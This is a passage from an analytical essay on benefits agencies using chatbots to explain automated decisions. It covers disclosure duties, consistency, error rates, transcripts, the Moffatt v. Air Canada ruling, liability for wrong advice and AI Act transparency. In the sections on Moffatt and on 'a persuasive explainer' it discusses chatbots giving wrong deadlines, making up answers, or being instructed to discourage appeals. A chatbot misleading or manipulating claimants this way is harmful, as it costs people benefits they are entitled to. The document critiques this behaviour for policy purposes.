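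The agency therefore has to give some information without being asked. A workable test is whether the person could lose money or a right without noticing if nobody told her. By this test, the agency has to tell her the data behind the result, the facts that made a difference, the grounds of any decision, the effect on payments and the deadline for a challenge. Another example is the consequence stated on page 14 of the Danish guideline on disability grants, that an applicant who ignores a request for information will probably be refused. The average effect of a recent move on the score fails the test, so the agency can wait to explain it until someone asks.

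An agency could program the chatbot to begin with all this, but that opening message would in effect be a letter, and its important parts would scroll out of sight as the conversation continued.

### Different answers to people in the same position

Suppose two households have identical files, each with a corrected payslip. One asks a chatbot about income and finds the mistake, while the other asks about the move and doesn't. A fixed letter gives both the same chance to find the mistake, although one household may read the letter more carefully. People who are articulate, patient and used to dealing with officials will probably get more out of a chatbot, so those who most need an explanation may get the worst one.

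Some variation comes from the software, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions and an update can change its answers. Answers can vary harmlessly in wording or length, and adapting to the reader is much of the point of dialogue, but differences in the facts, the reasons, the deadline or the available remedy amount to unequal treatment. The agency could test for these by asking the chatbot the same questions about the same files in formal language, in misspelt text and in translation, and checking whether the substance stays the same. It would have to repeat the test after each update, which is one use for the change log in Caputo's dossier.

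### Many conversations, scattered errors

Suppose 98% of the chatbot's answers are right and each household asks five questions. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five answers are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Out of 10,000 households, roughly 960 would get at least one wrong answer.

A mistake in a standard letter can mislead all 10,000, which is worse, but because it is the same mistake each time, one adviser can spot it and the agency can correct it for everybody. The chatbot's 960 households might have been misled about different things, and few would know. Caputo's idea of checking samples suits this problem if the checkers compare the answers with the files and don't just judge whether they sound balanced.

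Chalkidis and colleagues argue that a case worker or municipality can't reasonably take responsibility for a chatbot's reply without seeing valid legal reasoning that supports it. This is a good argument for rule-based designs, but it does little to excuse an agency that has chosen another kind. An agency shouldn't offer a chatbot's answers as its explanation if nobody there can take responsibility for them.

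### The record

A transcript is good evidence of what the agency told a person but poor evidence of why it acted, and an appeal body needs to know both. If the chatbot wrote that the move had added 0.6 to z, the transcript proves that the household was told this. To find out whether it was true and why the agency acted, the appeal body needs the data as they stood on the day, the version of the formula, the threshold, a log of who did what, and the official's reasons.

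People should also get the transcript. Since May 2023, Finnish law has required authorities to let people save the messages they exchange with an automated adviser, according to the Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lag om ändring av lagen* (2026), a bill on automated official advice. Authorities must also check the content beforehand and name someone to monitor its quality. The requirement to check content beforehand excludes many AI chatbots, because nobody can check every sentence a language model might write. The bill would replace that requirement with a duty to ensure the advice is lawful, both before launch and during use. The government wants the change to take effect on 1 January 2027 or soon afterwards. The Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland (2026) agreed that rules allowing such advice are necessary in principle.

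A transcript can also be used against the person, for example if someone in the household types, "I think I forgot to report some wages in September." The Finnish bill warns that information an authority stores during automated advice may influence how it handles the person's case later, even if a human takes over. The agency should say at the start whether the inspector will see the conversation. If she will, sensible people will ask fewer questions, so the chatbot will explain less. It would be better to keep the conversation from her unless the household chooses to submit it.

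### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer concerns Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

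In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and won $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

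The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is a weak precedent for a benefits claimant. In a message to fellow legal scholars, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it cited, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether those terms would have protected the airline. The airline's duty of care came from its commercial relationship with a customer, which a benefits office doesn't have with a claimant. The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on the chatbot's false statement, but it did not hold that the chatbot had changed the airline's fare rules.

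### When an agency gives wrong advice

That last point matters more in public law, because an official usually can't create an entitlement by promising one. The US Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981). A Social Security employee wrongly told Ann Hansen that she didn't qualify for a benefit, and he didn't advise her to apply in writing anyway, although his manual required it. She applied about a year later, after learning that she did qualify. The Court refused to backdate her payments as if she had applied at the first meeting, because the statute required an application and the agency's regulations required it to be in writing.

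English law protects a legitimate expectation, which can arise when an authority makes a clear and unambiguous statement without relevant qualifications to a person who has told it all the relevant facts. A chatbot's reply about the household's own file might meet this standard more easily than a general web page. But courts can allow an authority to depart from its statement for a good enough public reason, and they won't normally order it to pay money that Parliament has not authorised.

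German social law is more generous to people whom a benefits agency has advised badly. Agencies have a duty to advise, and if one gives bad advice, the courts can require it to put the person in the position that correct advice would have produced, as far as it lawfully can. For example, the agency may have to treat a late application as if it had arrived on time. But a promise to make a particular decision binds the agency only if it is in writing, and a chat message may not meet the formal requirements. According to the bill, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to advise people and to protect their legitimate expectations, and the constitution lets people claim damages for unlawful official acts.

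Under all these rules, a claimant who believes a chatbot can still suffer for its mistake. An agency can make this worse by adding a disclaimer under the chat window that answers may be wrong and have no legal force. In England, the disclaimer could count as a qualification that defeats a legitimate expectation. But the agency couldn't then plausibly claim that the chatbot's answers are the explanation it owes, because it has told people not to rely on them. Caputo's non-binding chatbot makes sense as an aid to reading an official document, but much less sense as a replacement for one.

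The agency could instead promise to bear the consequences of wrong answers wherever the law allows. It would accept late documents, waive penalties and reopen decisions if a transcript showed that its chatbot had misled someone. None of this would require it to pay a benefit that the law doesn't provide.

The Finnish bill also identifies the risk that wrong advice may persuade someone not to claim a benefit she is due, with serious effects on her finances. The advice could then itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the authority never issued a formal decision. If the household's agency used a chatbot to explain an automated decision, and the chatbot told people that they had nothing to correct, that answer could count as a second automated decision.

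### Knowing that it is a machine

People can judge how far to trust an answer only if they know what produced it. Article 50 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are interacting with AI. The information must be clear, accessible and given no later than the first interaction. The duty doesn't apply if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and the postponement of the high-risk rules didn't affect it.

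A benefits agency can be a provider, because the term includes public authorities that have a system developed and put it into service under their own name, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission also wants the exception for obvious cases read narrowly. Its full advice is in *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published two weeks before the duty began. A chatbot called "Anna" with a photograph of a clerk would plainly need a notice, and an agency would be unwise to omit one from any chatbot.

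Article 50 has gaps, however. It covers a genuine two-way exchange, so a menu of prepared replies may fall outside it. If a language model drafts a letter about one household's case, the text should contain a mark that software can detect, but the household needn't see any notice, because the duty to label AI-written text visibly applies only to text published to inform the public. Article 50 also doesn't require the chatbot's answers to be correct or give anyone a right to speak to a person. Under its sixth paragraph, other transparency duties continue to apply, so a notice saying "You are talking to an AI" doesn't satisfy Article 86.

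### People without a chatbot, and people who need a person

Some people can't use a chatbot because they have no internet connection, can't prove their identity online or can't type easily. In Finland, Suomi.fi's *Public authorities to begin primarily sending digital mail to users* (2026) announced that from April authorities would send digital messages by default to adults who already use digital services. Paper remains an option, and nothing changes for people who don't use those services. An agency with a chatbot could likewise avoid forcing people online by sending everyone a complete letter. A spoken version of the chatbot might even help people who struggle with the letter, such as claimants who have trouble reading.

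Access to a human also matters because staff may be able to correct mistakes. Finnish law requires authorities to let people continue their business with a member of staff, and the bill keeps this right to human advice. A chatbot that can explain the mistake but otherwise only repeat the deadline does not help the household fix it, and a call-centre worker who reads out the same answer adds little. The household needs someone who can look at its payslip, correct the entry, have the score recalculated and cancel the inspection.

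### Officials rationalise too

An AI-written explanation might be a rationalisation, but Caputo replies that officials' written reasons have the same problem. The law requires officials to give their true reasons, but nobody can see into their minds to check, so the rule has limited effect.

Officials aren't always candid either, so an agency shouldn't reject chatbots by comparing them with perfectly candid clerks. But an official can be questioned at a hearing about what she wrote, and she may contradict herself or admit that she followed the score. Also, an official who slants her explanations to avoid appeals affects only her own cases, while a manager who adds "reassure the customer that the decision is final" to a chatbot's instructions affects every case that day.

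The instruction leaves a trace, which gives software an advantage over people. An auditor can read the instruction, remove it and run the same questions again to see what changes. So Caputo's comparison favours the machine only if the agency keeps the instructions and transcripts and lets outsiders examine them. The comparison hardly applies to the score itself, since the agency can store the exact calculation.

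### A persuasive explainer

Caputo expects better explanations to make people more willing to accept decisions that go against them. This is welcome when the decisions are right but dangerous when they are wrong, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanations could sometimes do people more harm than good. In the loan experiment, people using a language-model chatbot abandoned correct answers, which suggests that the danger is real, although they weren't defending their own income.

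Agencies could easily mistake this harm for success. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency refuses 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong:

| | Letter only | Letter and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 60 | 40 |
| Appeals by people rightly refused | 140 | 60 |
| Total appeals | 200 | 100 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 40% |

The chatbot has halved the number of appeals, and those that remain are stronger, which would look excellent in the agency's annual report. But 20 more people have lost a benefit they were entitled to, and they don't appear in any of the agency's statistics because they didn't appeal. To find them, somebody would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals in which the person used the chatbot and then didn't appeal.

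A chatbot can discourage people from appealing without arguing against it. The sample letter's advice about what the claimant "would need to provide" implies that the refusal was right on the evidence the agency had. If she has already sent the medical report and the agency has lost it, she may conclude that her report wasn't good enough. It would be better to ask her what she sent and show her what the agency received. Caputo's rule that the chatbot shouldn't recommend whether to appeal doesn't solve this problem, because people will draw their own conclusion from a list of missing evidence.

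### The chatbot contradicts the letter

The household's letter gives 15 January as the deadline for proof of the corrected payslip. On 10 January the chatbot gives the deadline as the end of the month, and the household sends the payslip on the 20th. The agency could argue that the household had the right date in its letter, so its reliance on the chatbot was less reasonable than Moffatt's. But the agency set this deadline itself and can accept the payslip late. If it refused, it would carry out an inspection that its own rule doesn't justify. Missing a statutory deadline for an appeal is harder to remedy, because the appeal body may have only limited power to extend it. Where it has that power, a mistake by the agency's chatbot should count as a good reason for an extension.

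Suppose the letter lists income changes, the supplement and the move as reasons, but the chatbot says the move played no part. A rule that the letter always prevails would establish which reasons the agency must defend, but not which account is true. The chatbot's answer may be made up, or the letter may come from an old template while the chatbot runs the current formula. The agency has to recalculate the score from its records and, if the letter was wrong, send a new one with a new deadline. It should also look for other households that got the same wrong account.

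### The household's own assistant

The household might paste the letter into its own AI assistant instead of using the agency's chatbot. The assistant could translate the letter, pick out the deadline and draft a reply about the payslip, and it would have no reason to discourage a complaint. If the letter included the formula and the threshold, the assistant could work out that p falls to about 0.18 when A is 0, and tell the household that the inspection should not go ahead.

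But the assistant has only the information about the case that the household gives it. It can't see which income changes the agency recorded unless the letter lists them, and it can't tell whether an official read the file. If asked why the supplement counts, it may offer a sensible guess unrelated to this agency's reasons. If it gets the deadline wrong, the household can't rely on *Moffatt* against the agency, because the agency had no part in the answer. The household would also be sharing details of its income and benefits with a company.

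The agency also cannot leave the explaining to such assistants. Article 86 places the duty on the deployer, and some claimants have no assistant or only a poor one. Caputo warns of a similar inequality when well-funded groups can pay for better AI than ordinary people. The agency can make its letters useful to any helper, human or machine, by including the dated entries, the calculation and the rule behind it. An assistant can explain little from a vague letter, and its fluent paraphrase may hide how little the agency disclosed.

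### What dialogue adds to a letter

Once the household has a full letter, a chatbot can help explain it. It can explain "housing supplement" to someone who knows the payment by another name, find the payslip that the October entry is based on, or calculate what would have happened without the move. It can do this outside office hours and in other languages, such as Somali. Unlike a letter, it can also check whether the person has understood by asking what she plans to send and by when, much as nurses ask patients to repeat instructions.

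The letter gives the household information it wouldn't have thought to ask for, and gives an appeal body a fixed statement to test. If the agency cuts the benefit, the official has to supply the reasons and the legal ground herself, before any conversation about them. Someone at the agency must also have the authority to act on what the household discovers. An agency that provides all of these can add a chatbot and treat its answers as help with the explanation. If it removes any of them because it has a chatbot, it no longer gives the household everything it owes.
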